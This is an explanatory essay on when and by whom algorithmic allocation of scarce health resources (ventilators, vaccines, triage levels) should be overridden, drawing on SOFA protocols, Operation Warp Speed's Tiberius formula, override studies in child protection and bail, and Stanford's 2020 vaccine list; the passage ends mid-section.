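# Overriding allocation algorithms in a health emergency: authority, procedure and political pressure

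## Allocation algorithms in health emergencies, and what overriding them means

An allocation algorithm is a rule or model that ranks claims on a scarce resource or divides the resource among claimants. In a health emergency, the resource may be a ventilator, an intensive care bed, a shipment of vaccine or a doctor's time. The algorithm may be a single line of arithmetic or a statistical model trained on the records of past patients. An override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, as when a doctor gives the last ventilator to the patient ranked second, or a governor sends a county more doses than the formula specified.

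During the COVID-19 pandemic, American agencies and hospital systems used dozens of such algorithms for vaccines alone, according to *Where do coronavirus vaccine doses go and who gets them*, a February 2021 New York Times article that San Jose Inside reprinted. Some were automated systems, others were plain priority lists, and a few conflicted with one another.

### From a shortage to a decision

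Most allocation systems follow roughly the same steps. Somebody decides what is scarce and who has a claim on it. The algorithm takes in data about the claimants, such as blood tests, ages, census counts or last week's infections, and calculates a score for each patient or a share for each place. A person then acts on the result by sending a shipment, assigning a bed or refusing the claim.

The middle step comes in two main designs. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers, most of them about healthcare. Some algorithms rank individuals, for example to find the patient most likely to survive with a donated liver. At least 60% of the papers instead optimised over the whole group, which for donated organs could mean looking for the set of matches with the highest average survival. The designer also has to choose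 a goal. A hospital could minimise waiting times with a fixed number of beds, or minimise the number of beds needed to keep waits tolerable. Only about a third of the papers gave any ethical reasoning for their goal. So an official who objects to a ranking may accept the calculation but disagree with the goal, which its designers may never have justified.

Public health agencies have often used cruder methods. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) describes two common ones, allocating supplies according to the most recent observed data and dividing them in proportion to population.

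### A bedside score, a vaccine formula and a triage model

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. Clinicians score each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24, and a higher total means a sicker patient. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025), a guide to that year's updated version, notes that SOFA's designers meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death. American states nonetheless adopted the original for their crisis standards of care, the rules for rationing treatment when a declared shortage makes normal care impossible. In 2020, *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* found that 15 of 26 state guidelines recommended SOFA for allocating ventilators.

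A SOFA score determines a patient's priority only once someone sets cut-offs. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, a 2024 simulation study, describes several sets of cut-offs. New York's 2015 guideline puts patients scoring 7 or less in the first tier, 8 to 11 in the second and 12 or more in the third, with a lottery to break ties. Maryland's protocol gives one point (the highest priority) for a score of 8 or less and up to four points for higher scores, then adds three if the patient will probably die within a year from another illness. A patient with a SOFA score of 8 and no such illness is therefore in New York's second tier but Maryland's highest priority group. New York also excludes some patients at the outset and reconsiders each ventilator allocation after a fixed trial period, as *Simulating crisis triage* (2026) explains. Under such rules, a triage officer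 or committee, separate from the clinicians treating the patient, usually applies the criteria. Critics have also questioned the score's fairness because its accuracy differs between racial groups. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (2026) examines this problem in the new version.

Tiberius, a software platform built by the data company Palantir, allocated vaccines to places rather than to individual patients. The US government's Operation Warp Speed used it to divide COVID-19 vaccines among states, territories, some large cities and five federal entities. The US Department of War's *Pro Rata Vaccine Distribution is Fair, Equitable*, an official account from 2020, gives the formula. Planners entered an estimate of the coming supply, subtracted about 5% as a safety stock and divided the rest in proportion to adult population. If they expected a million doses,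 they would hold back 50,000, and a state with 4% of the adults would get 38,000. VentureBeat reported in December 2020 that manufacturers gave their supply figures on Thursday, the algorithm ran on Friday, states finalised their orders on Saturday and the doses arrived on Monday.

People disagreed about how much of the allocation the Tiberius software determined. An official email from October 2020, published by the watchdog group American Oversight, said the platform would "compute allocation quantities" for each jurisdiction. The US military's Indo-Pacific Command described it as giving "decision support to leaders". Some health officials and researchers called it a black box, and Rebecca Weintraub of Harvard Medical School asked why states were getting different numbers of doses than they expected. VentureBeat listed vaccine uptake among its variables, but uptake does not appear in the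 official formula. If the official account is complete, the software did one subtraction and one division, and people made the real choices. Health Secretary Alex Azar had approved dividing the doses by population on November 6, 2020, and governors and agencies still chose the recipients. But a state that received fewer doses than it expected had few ways to check the calculation.

The third kind of system learns from data. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the tool's vendor, describe one in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The model uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and mode of arrival to estimate the risk of three outcomes: critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. Thresholds convert these risks into a recommended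 level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation and an explanation within seconds, and may assign a different level. After the tool was introduced, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%.

The study looked at crowding and patient flow, not at rationing under crisis standards of care, and sorting patients differently does not necessarily help them. Ashour (2026), a systematic review, pooled four studies of AI triage in adult emergency departments and found an AUC of 0.874. This means that, given one patient who later deteriorated and one who did not, the models ranked the first as riskier about 87 times in 100. The review concludes that such figures do not establish that patients have better outcomes.

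### Recommendations, directives and kinds of override

A triage tool recommends a level, but the nurse decides which level to assign. A state health department using Tiberius did not have comparable freedom. It could choose which clinics to supply, but it could not give itself more doses, so its allocation was binding, whatever the federal government called the software. If an algorithm's output takes effect unless someone intervenes, overriding it requires a person with the power to stop it, and the institution has to specify who that is.

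Overrides also differ in scope. A single-case exception changes the result for one patient, site or shipment and leaves the rule unchanged. Oklahoma officials made this kind of exception to correct particular shipments when they found that a federal formula had overestimated how many doses nursing homes needed, and they moved the surplus to people aged 65 or over living elsewhere.

A rule change alters the criteria, the weights or the reserves (shares of the supply set aside for a group or area) for everyone from then on. Operation Warp Speed changed its rule for tribal populations. Each Indian health facility could choose to get vaccine from the federal Indian Health Service or from its state, and planners saw that states serving many such facilities might run short. They gave those states an extra population-based share, called a "sovereign nation supplement". Tennessee changed its rule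 by sending additional doses to 35 hard-hit counties. It used the Social Vulnerability Index, which scores how deprived an area is.

Suspension replaces the algorithm entirely with a stated substitute, such as a lottery or first come, first served. Choosing the substitute is itself an allocation decision. First come, first served, for example, favours whoever can reach the hospital soonest.

Officials can also change an allocation by leaving the formula alone and changing its inputs. Four of the five federal entities in the Tiberius formula supplied their own population figures. For the fifth, the Defense Department, Operation Warp Speed's leadership approved a working figure because service members, their families and military retirees overlapped with the populations of the states and the Veterans Health Administration. When supply is fixed, a higher figure for one claimant means fewer doses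 for the others. The officials disclosed this adjustment and explained it. If they had secretly picked the number to reach a preferred allotment, they would have overridden the formula without declaring it.

The same thing can happen at a bedside. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (2020) found that using the worst value of each variable led to different SOFA scores for patients, so whoever decides which reading to enter can move a patient across a cut-off. Some changes to inputs are legitimate. The census survey behind Tiberius may undercount unauthorised immigrants and tribal communities, and fixing a wrong count makes the formula work better. A change is a correction rather than a disguised override if the official would make it for every claimant without first checking who gains.

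### Two demands of equity

Equity is the stated reason for many overrides. *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?* distinguishes two kinds of equity in vaccine allocation. Horizontal equity means that those with similar needs get similar access. Vertical equity concerns priority among those with different needs, and in practice it often means putting disadvantaged groups first.

Treating people with the same need alike is harder when doses are allocated to places rather than individuals. Two states may receive the same number of doses per adult even though one has many more elderly residents. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* notes that some territories began vaccinating lower-priority groups while others could not yet cover their higher-priority ones. People with the same need therefore had different chances of getting a dose depending on where they lived.

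The two demands can also conflict. Suppose two patients have the same medical risk, but one lives in a deprived district. Equal treatment of equal need gives them the same chance at a dose, while priority for the disadvantaged gives the patient from the deprived district a better chance. In their 2020 framework for COVID-19 vaccines, the US National Academies called for both equal concern and the mitigation of health inequities. Keithley, Bonner and Pemmaraju (2025), in *Models and Algorithms for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in Vaccine Allocation*, note that these principles may conflict. In their simulation of Johnson County, Iowa, however, they substantially reduced the gap in outcomes for a protected group with almost no increase in overall disease. This result comes from a model of one county, and the approach worked well only when the disease model included the group's higher risk.

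Whether an allocation looks equitable depends heavily on the measure used. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) applied existing federal guidelines to a hypothetical 100 million doses and found that about 17.5% would go to Black and Indigenous people. That is more than their 15.5% share of the population but much less than their 28.7% age-adjusted share of COVID-19 deaths. An official could cite one correct figure to call this allocation generous and the other to call it unjust. The choice of measure has also changed conclusions about global allocation. Judging by health burden, *Was the Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines Globally Fair and Equitable?* (2025) concludes that the countries treated inequitably were middle-income ones with many excess deaths, such as Peru and Indonesia, and not low-income ones.

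### Two senses of "political"

Officials cannot determine from the data alone which measure to use, so politics has a legitimate role in that choice. Oregon put teachers ahead of the elderly, which could help schools reopen, while New Jersey put smokers ahead of educators, which could save lives. These are choices between public values, and accountable officials can make and defend them. *Who decides who goes first?* (2025) adds that the choice of decision-maker matters in itself, because it can make the result more or less fair.

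In the other sense, "political" means favours or partisan advantage, such as doses for a donor's clinic or ventilators for districts that voted for the governing party. People ordinarily use the word without distinguishing the two senses. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* criticises organisations for choosing their procedures for political support instead of scientific criteria, but political support may mean only that elected governments agreed on a procedure.

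It may not be possible to tell from a shipment alone which kind of politics produced it. Haywood County, Tennessee, had a coronavirus death rate more than double the state average, and it received extra doses under a method that also covered other hard-hit counties. If it had received the same doses because a legislator telephoned, the decision would have been much harder to defend, even though the county's need would have been just as great.

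### Accountability for reasonableness

If people cannot agree on the right allocation, they may still agree on a fair way of reaching one. That is the idea behind "accountability for reasonableness", which Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed in a 1997 article on health insurers, as *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* recounts. A fair procedure has to meet four conditions:

- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to the public.
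- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as bearing on the matter. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes such people as seeking terms they can justify to each other.
- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in the light of what they hear.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other conditions hold.

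The framework separates a legitimate decision from a right one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (2021) compares this to a criminal trial, where one can accept that a "not guilty" verdict was properly reached and still think it mistaken. This gives a demanding but usable test for overrides. A governor who moves ventilators from one hospital to another would have to publish the move and the reason for it, and give patients at the hospital that lost them somewhere to object. Those patients would also have to be able to recognise the reason as relevant, which rules out "the other hospital is in my district". Tiberius itself would partly meet the test, since officials announced the basic formula but left researchers asking for the methods behind the weekly estimates.

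The test can rule out bad reasons but cannot rank good ones, so both Oregon's order and New Jersey's might pass. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, call this approach arguably the dominant one in health policy, but note that it does not require public participation and that its case for deliberation depends on justice being indeterminate. They argue that where justice plainly requires one answer, deliberation is unnecessary and could even make the decision worse. If a patient is ranked last because of a mistyped blood result, correcting the error quickly matters far more than debating the ranking.

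### A proposal for elected officials

Emergencies tend to push these decisions upwards. Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues (2026), a Johns Hopkins team writing in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, start from the fact that governors and other elected officials often take over choices that health experts would normally make, frequently without public health training. They propose a life cycle for AI tools in six phases:

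1. Define the problem, the decisions at stake and the consequences of getting them wrong.
2. Develop the model and validate it, including its performance for different groups.
3. Build it into existing workflows, test it and train its users.
4. Deploy it in the emergency, with human officials keeping ultimate authority.
5. Monitor its accuracy and adapt it.
6. Evaluate it afterwards.

For the third phase, Campbell and colleagues call for "clear protocols for human validation and override of AI recommendations". They also want officials to be able to send particular outputs to experts for review and to log their disagreements, and they want agencies to set criteria in advance for retiring a failing model. In their worked example, a model forecasts hospital demand during an influenza season. When a more severe strain appears, the model underestimates admissions, and human reviewers notice within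 48 hours and adjust the figures by hand.

This is sensible advice about model error, but it omits most of an override procedure. In the example, epidemiologists correct a forecast, and nobody has to take a bed from one hospital and give it to another. The proposal does not specify whether a governor may override alone or needs a health officer's agreement, which grounds count, how long an override lasts or who can reverse it. Entries in the disagreement log are also used to retrain the model, so unless somebody sorts them first, a favour to a political ally would go into the data alongside a genuine clinical correction. The scheme also leaves ultimate authority with the officials whom donors, legislators and voters will lobby.

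## How much discretion to allow: evidence on human overrides

Letting officials make the final decision, as Campbell and colleagues propose, helps patients only if the officials are right often enough when they disagree with the algorithm. An institution can make overrides easy (one click, no explanation), make them hard (a second signature), or allow them only on listed grounds. Most of the relevant research comes from child protection, courts and shops, where people routinely override algorithms and someone later counts the results. The findings conflict. Child-protection workers in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the bail judges in one large American city could have made better overrides by choosing them at random.

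Most of the algorithms in these studies are regressions or point scores from the 2010s, so the results are better evidence about how people treat advice than about what current AI can do.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a correct override gains 1 unit of benefit and a wrong one loses 1.5. The loss might be larger because moving a patient or a shipment causes delay. If a share *p* of overrides are correct, the average result per override is *p* − 1.5 × (1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%. If 70 out of 100 overrides are correct, the institution gains 70 units and loses 45, for a net gain of 25. If only 50 are correct, it has a net loss of 25.

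In general, where a correct override gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, overriding pays when *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). The threshold depends on the ratio of the two:

| Loss from a wrong override, as a multiple of the gain from a correct one | Share of overrides that must be correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |

If the staff time spent processing each override counts as a further loss of 0.1 units, whether or not the override is correct, the threshold rises from 60% to 64%.

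In emergency triage, the threshold depends on the direction of the override. Ashour projected that, depending on the assumptions, AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms in 10,000 emergency visits. At the least favourable ends of both ranges, there would be ten more false alarms for each missed case avoided, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm.

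Suppose ranking a patient too low is ten times as bad as ranking one too high. A nurse who raises the urgency of a patient the model ranked low gains 10 if she is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, so she needs to be right only about 9% of the time. If she lowers a patient's urgency, she needs to be right about 91% of the time. A department could sensibly let nurses upgrade patients on a hunch but require a second opinion for downgrades. This asymmetry shrinks when there are no spare beds, because every patient who moves up pushes somebody else back.

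Counting correct decisions can be misleading unless the count reflects the harm each mistake causes. In work on chest X-rays described in Kellogg Insight's *AI takes on triage* (2026), Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem compared a model that diagnoses patients before ranking them with one that ranks them directly. The direct model did more to reduce the total harm from waiting. Van Mieghem argues that such a system should aim to limit the harm of making the wrong patient wait too long, which is a different goal from diagnosing accurately.

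### Why a good doctor can be a bad overrider

The break-even share applies only to cases where the person and the algorithm disagree, and a skilled person can do badly in those cases. Suppose an algorithm gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right and a doctor gets 80% right, with unrelated errors. The doctor alone is right in 8% of all cases (0.8 × 0.1), and the algorithm alone is right in 18% (0.9 × 0.2). When they disagree, the doctor is therefore right only 31% of the time (8 in 26), which is far below 60%.

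If a new strain of the disease cut the algorithm's accuracy to 60% while the doctor remained as accurate as before, she alone would be right in 32% of cases and the algorithm alone in 12%, so 73% of her overrides would be correct. A rule that restricts overrides may thus save lives in an ordinary influenza season but lead to more deaths in a new pandemic. Better models strengthen the case for restricting overrides. If the algorithm were right 95% of the time, only 17% of the same doctor's overrides would be correct.

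These figures depend on the assumption that errors are unrelated. A doctor who overrides the algorithm only when she has information it lacks can do much better than the figures suggest.

### Child-protection workers

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test of whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. From August 2016, staff at the county's child-protection hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decided whether to investigate a call. The score came from statistical models that used family records to predict whether a child would enter foster care or be the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of foster care was 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

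The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and analysed decisions on 11,802 referrals.

The workers' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than they followed the scores on their screens. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They were generally worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all calls the system marked as mandatory but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The investigations supported their judgement. In the 11-to-15 band, the agency later offered services to more than half of the investigated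 families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

This is good evidence that people can catch a broken calculation, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a working one, since the "correct" score was only the one the model should have displayed. Most of the errors were also small. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could look up the underlying records themselves and had made these decisions for years without a score. Staff who joined later might do worse, and so might a triage officer who sees only a patient's total score, not the blood results behind it.

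The same county's data are the main evidence that overrides can reduce racial gaps. After the county supplied corrected records, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier analysis led by Cheng. If the agency had followed the algorithm alone, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the algorithm investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

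But before the algorithm was introduced, the gap was only 7.8 points. The workers mostly kept the algorithm from widening the disparity, and did little to reduce the one they had produced on their own. The algorithm-only policy would also have investigated more children of both races, so the comparison does not hold the number of investigations constant.

In the original analysis, the algorithm alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but with the corrected records it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate. They add that workers were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the algorithm, so scoring them on its targets may be unfair.

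A randomised trial gives stronger evidence in favour of discretion. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 child-protection referrals discussed by teams of about five social workers. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of removal to foster care. Teams did not have to consult or follow the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

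Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. The workers did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that, when the score summarised the family's history, they paid more attention to recent changes in the child's life. The largest gains came in complex cases, including those where workers said they were unsure.

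One explanation from Grimon and Mills is that the algorithm predicted how much danger a child was in, while the workers may also have considered how much an investigation would help. The same distinction matters when rationing ventilators, because the patient most likely to die may also be one whom a ventilator cannot save. A clinician therefore has a good reason to depart from an algorithm that ranks patients by risk when the aim is to treat those who will benefit.

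The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who did not, and both groups were free to decide, so it does not show that the overrides themselves caused the gain. Having the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically infeasible, so the trial had no such group. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how one would have fared, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better on both results and equity. They also found that gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but those changes were not statistically significant and only 4% of the children were Black.

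### Bail judges and merchants

Bail judges provide the strongest evidence against free discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A point score based on factors such as age and criminal record produced a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges could override it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

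The quality of those overrides is hard to measure. A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and new arrests simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, they could track how misconduct changed from strict judges to lenient ones and extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone.

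Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones on mental health,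 substance abuse and financial resources.

Letting only the best 10% override would require identifying them, and a hospital could not do that from their results in time to use them. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, yet the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to tell who was in the top 10%. A triage officer in a surge will make far fewer decisions. The stronger judges had served about as long as the weaker ones, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

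The law gave these judges one narrow aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct, so mercy shown for some other reason could appear as a mistake in the analysis. Public health officials have several legitimate aims, and an override that makes allocation somewhat less efficient but helps a neglected district may be a success by their standards. The bail findings are most relevant where a person claims to predict an outcome better than the algorithm.

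Retail has an even simpler aim, which is profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, by Kesavan and Kushwaha, describes an experiment at a chain selling replacement car parts. A tool flagged products to remove from stores, and merchants could override it to keep them on the shelves. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall.

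They raised it, however, for products whose sales were still growing, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool has little sales data on a new product, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. If so, the closest parallel in a health emergency is the first few weeks of an outbreak, when past patients are a poor guide to present ones.

### Following advice too readily, or selectively

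People sometimes override recommendations wrongly, but they also accept recommendations that they should reject. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available information that it is wrong. It can lead a nurse to miss a sick patient because no alert appeared (an error of omission) or to give needless treatment because one did (an error of commission). Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed suggests that complex tasks and time pressure, both common in an emergency, make automation bias worse. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

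Recommendations also change decisions by changing who gets the blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a reform in Kentucky, where judges already had a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not require money bail when the risk was low or moderate. In cases near the cut-off, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, although it was based on the same predictions as before. Albright argues that judges had less to lose from a mistake because they could share the blame with whoever had designed the system.

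The judges still departed from the recommendations often. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky by 37 percentage points. It rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. (A judge who sets no money bail has made a lenient decision, but that is not the same measure as whether the defendant leaves jail.)

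Those departures affected Black and white defendants differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Albright that found a larger racial gap after the reform, partly because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more and partly because judges overrode them more often for Black defendants. The lenient recommendation raised the use of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and differences between judges accounted for most of that gap. Hospitals could create a similar gap, even if each treated its own patients alike, should those serving white patients follow a generous recommendation and those serving Black patients override it.

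Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe a related failure in public administration, "selective adherence", in which officials follow advice when it matches a stereotype of the person concerned. An institution that checks only its overall override rate would miss both patterns.

Earlier research found that accountability reduced automation bias, but elections had a different effect on bail judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Elected officials in a pandemic may likewise follow or reject an algorithm depending on which choice is easier to defend at the time.

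In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) used evidence of this kind to attack the common assumption that a human decision-maker makes an algorithm safe. He compared what 41 human oversight policies ask of people with research on how people behave, and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. He argued that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a bad algorithm to junior staff.

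Green would keep people in the decision, but before an agency adopted an algorithm, he would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then to win public approval. The later trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that he was too pessimistic about what workers with good information and enough time can achieve. It also supports his remedy, because no one knew that the arrangement worked until it was tested. An agency could test its override procedure between emergencies, using old cases with errors deliberately added to some of the scores.

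### What the medical evidence adds

Recent studies in emergency departments report encouraging results for AI advice but provide little evidence on overrides. Cheng (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool for triage nurses. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. The tool that Levin and colleagues studied also left the final triage level to the nurse.

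These results measure the combined performance of nurses and software. A department could get the same results if its nurses accepted good advice but made poor overrides, or if the overrides produced most of the benefit. To tell which, researchers would need to compare patients whose nurse overrode the tool with similar patients whose nurse did not, or randomly vary how hard it is to override. For now, the 2025 and 2026 studies strengthen the case for giving advice to staff who keep the final decision, but they do not establish how much freedom those staff should have.

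Angelova and colleagues also review some older medical research that is more relevant here. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) examined departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They found that differences in how patients would respond to treatment did not justify most departures, and that many doctors chose no better than chance. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their decisions on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. Medical training alone evidently does not make someone good at deciding when to depart from a rule.

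### From courtrooms and shops to a health emergency

None of the field studies described here examined officials rationing treatment or vaccines in a declared emergency, so applying their findings to one requires some judgement about which conditions would still hold. An override is more likely to help if the person making it has relevant information that the algorithm lacks, has time to use it, and has learned from the results of earlier decisions.

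A clinician at the bedside often has information the algorithm lacks. She may know that a laboratory mixed up two samples, or that a patient has improved since the last blood test. A state official may know that a county's freezer has failed. Like the hotline workers in Allegheny County, these people can point to a specific fact that a colleague can check. A triage officer who relies on an impression of the patient that may not predict survival more closely resembles the weaker bail judges, who also had extra information but misjudged its value.

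The time available for a decision depends on what is being allocated. The bail judges usually decided from a written report, before hearings that generally lasted less than five minutes. Decisions about the last intensive care bed can be just as rushed. The weekly vaccine cycle under Tiberius was more like the child-protection meetings, because officials had about a day to review the numbers and could do so as a group.

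Feedback is likely to be the weakest of the three. A doctor who refuses a patient a ventilator may see him die but cannot know whether it would have saved him. Officials who divert vaccine learn about infections weeks later, when many other things have changed. The deaths that staff do witness may mislead them, just as one violent arrest misled the weaker judges about other defendants. A triage officer who has just lost a young patient may overrate the next one for reasons unrelated to the new patient's chances.

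Child protection does resemble rationing in one important way, since the agencies had a limited number of investigators and visiting one family meant not visiting another. A bail judge can release an extra defendant without detaining anyone else, although Angelova and colleagues corrected for this by holding the release rate fixed.

An emergency can also make the algorithm less accurate. Variants, new treatments and delayed reporting all weaken the link between old data and present patients, so staff will be right in a larger share of their disagreements with the algorithm. But their experience may also go out of date. Staff who learned from earlier patients can be as wrong about a new disease as the algorithm, and they may make the same errors, which would then go unnoticed.

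### How hard overriding should be

The evidence as a whole favours allowing overrides for stated reasons and making some reasons easier to use than others. A clinician or official who finds a wrong input, or a relevant fact that the algorithm never received, should be able to override the algorithm immediately. The Allegheny workers were good at overriding in such cases, and they could do it because they had access to the underlying records. An institution that hides the inputs from its staff loses much of the benefit of having them review the algorithm's decisions.

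The institution should make it harder for people to override the algorithm based on their own forecast of how a case will turn out. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, even though they had information it lacked, and the weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability overall, and differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the atrial fibrillation guidelines. Requiring a second opinion or a short written reason might stop some of these overrides, although no study here tested either measure directly. The institution can check whether the algorithm is starting to fail by comparing recent predictions with outcomes. If it is, the institution should loosen this restriction or suspend the algorithm.

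Objections based on equity usually concern a group, so case-by-case exceptions address them poorly. The Allegheny workers kept their algorithm from widening a racial gap, but in Kentucky discretion widened one. A rule change reaches everyone in the group, including patients whose doctors would never have asked for an exception.

Requiring approval does not necessarily stop staff from overriding an algorithm. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's agreement to reject a mandatory investigation, and they still rejected about a third of them. But approval may mainly restrict overrides in one direction. In the bail study, pretrial officers could propose overrides with a supervisor's consent, and nearly all of their proposals were for harsher treatment. Something similar happened at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement after it removed release recommendations from its risk tool. Release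 rates fell by half (Hausman 2024, cited in Albright), although the tool's predictions changed at the same time, which may explain part of the fall. Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often, even though it now recommended detention much more, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. A hospital that requires a second signature should therefore check whether the signers block generous and restrictive overrides equally.

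A cap on the number of overrides would be easier to run, but it would stop good overrides as well as bad ones. The best and worst bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often.

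## Choosing who may override

An institution can rarely tell from past results which staff override algorithms well, so it has to assign the power by position. Before an emergency, it needs to decide who may correct a score, make an exception, change the rule or stop the algorithm. Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, got into trouble in December 2020 with a vaccine allocation formula that nobody stopped in time.

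### The Stanford vaccine list

Stanford had 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for its first wave, too few for everyone who worked there. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020), a formula gave each employee a score from 0 to 3.48, and people with higher scores went first. Its authors had written the rules by hand, without machine learning. A slide showing the formula listed these inputs, as BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) and other reports describe:

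- age, with extra points for people aged 65 or over and 25 or under
- how common COVID-19 was among people in the same job and department, and what share of their tests were positive
- the share of all the hospital's COVID-19 tests that came from people in that job
- guidelines from the California Department of Public Health

Wamsley reported in *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* that only seven of more than 1,300 residents were among the first 5,000 people selected for vaccination. Residents are qualified doctors still in training, and many were treating COVID-19 patients. Their council complained that the list included senior doctors who had worked from home since March.

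The formula worked against residents in two ways. Doctors in their late twenties were too old for the points given to the youngest staff and decades too young for those given to older staff. Residents also rotate between units, so they had no assigned "location" to enter. That explanation comes from a chief resident's email quoted in Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, a reprinted ProPublica report. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who studies bias in medical algorithms, examined the formula and said in Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* that it seemed to put too much weight on who would become seriously ill and too little on who was likely to be infected.

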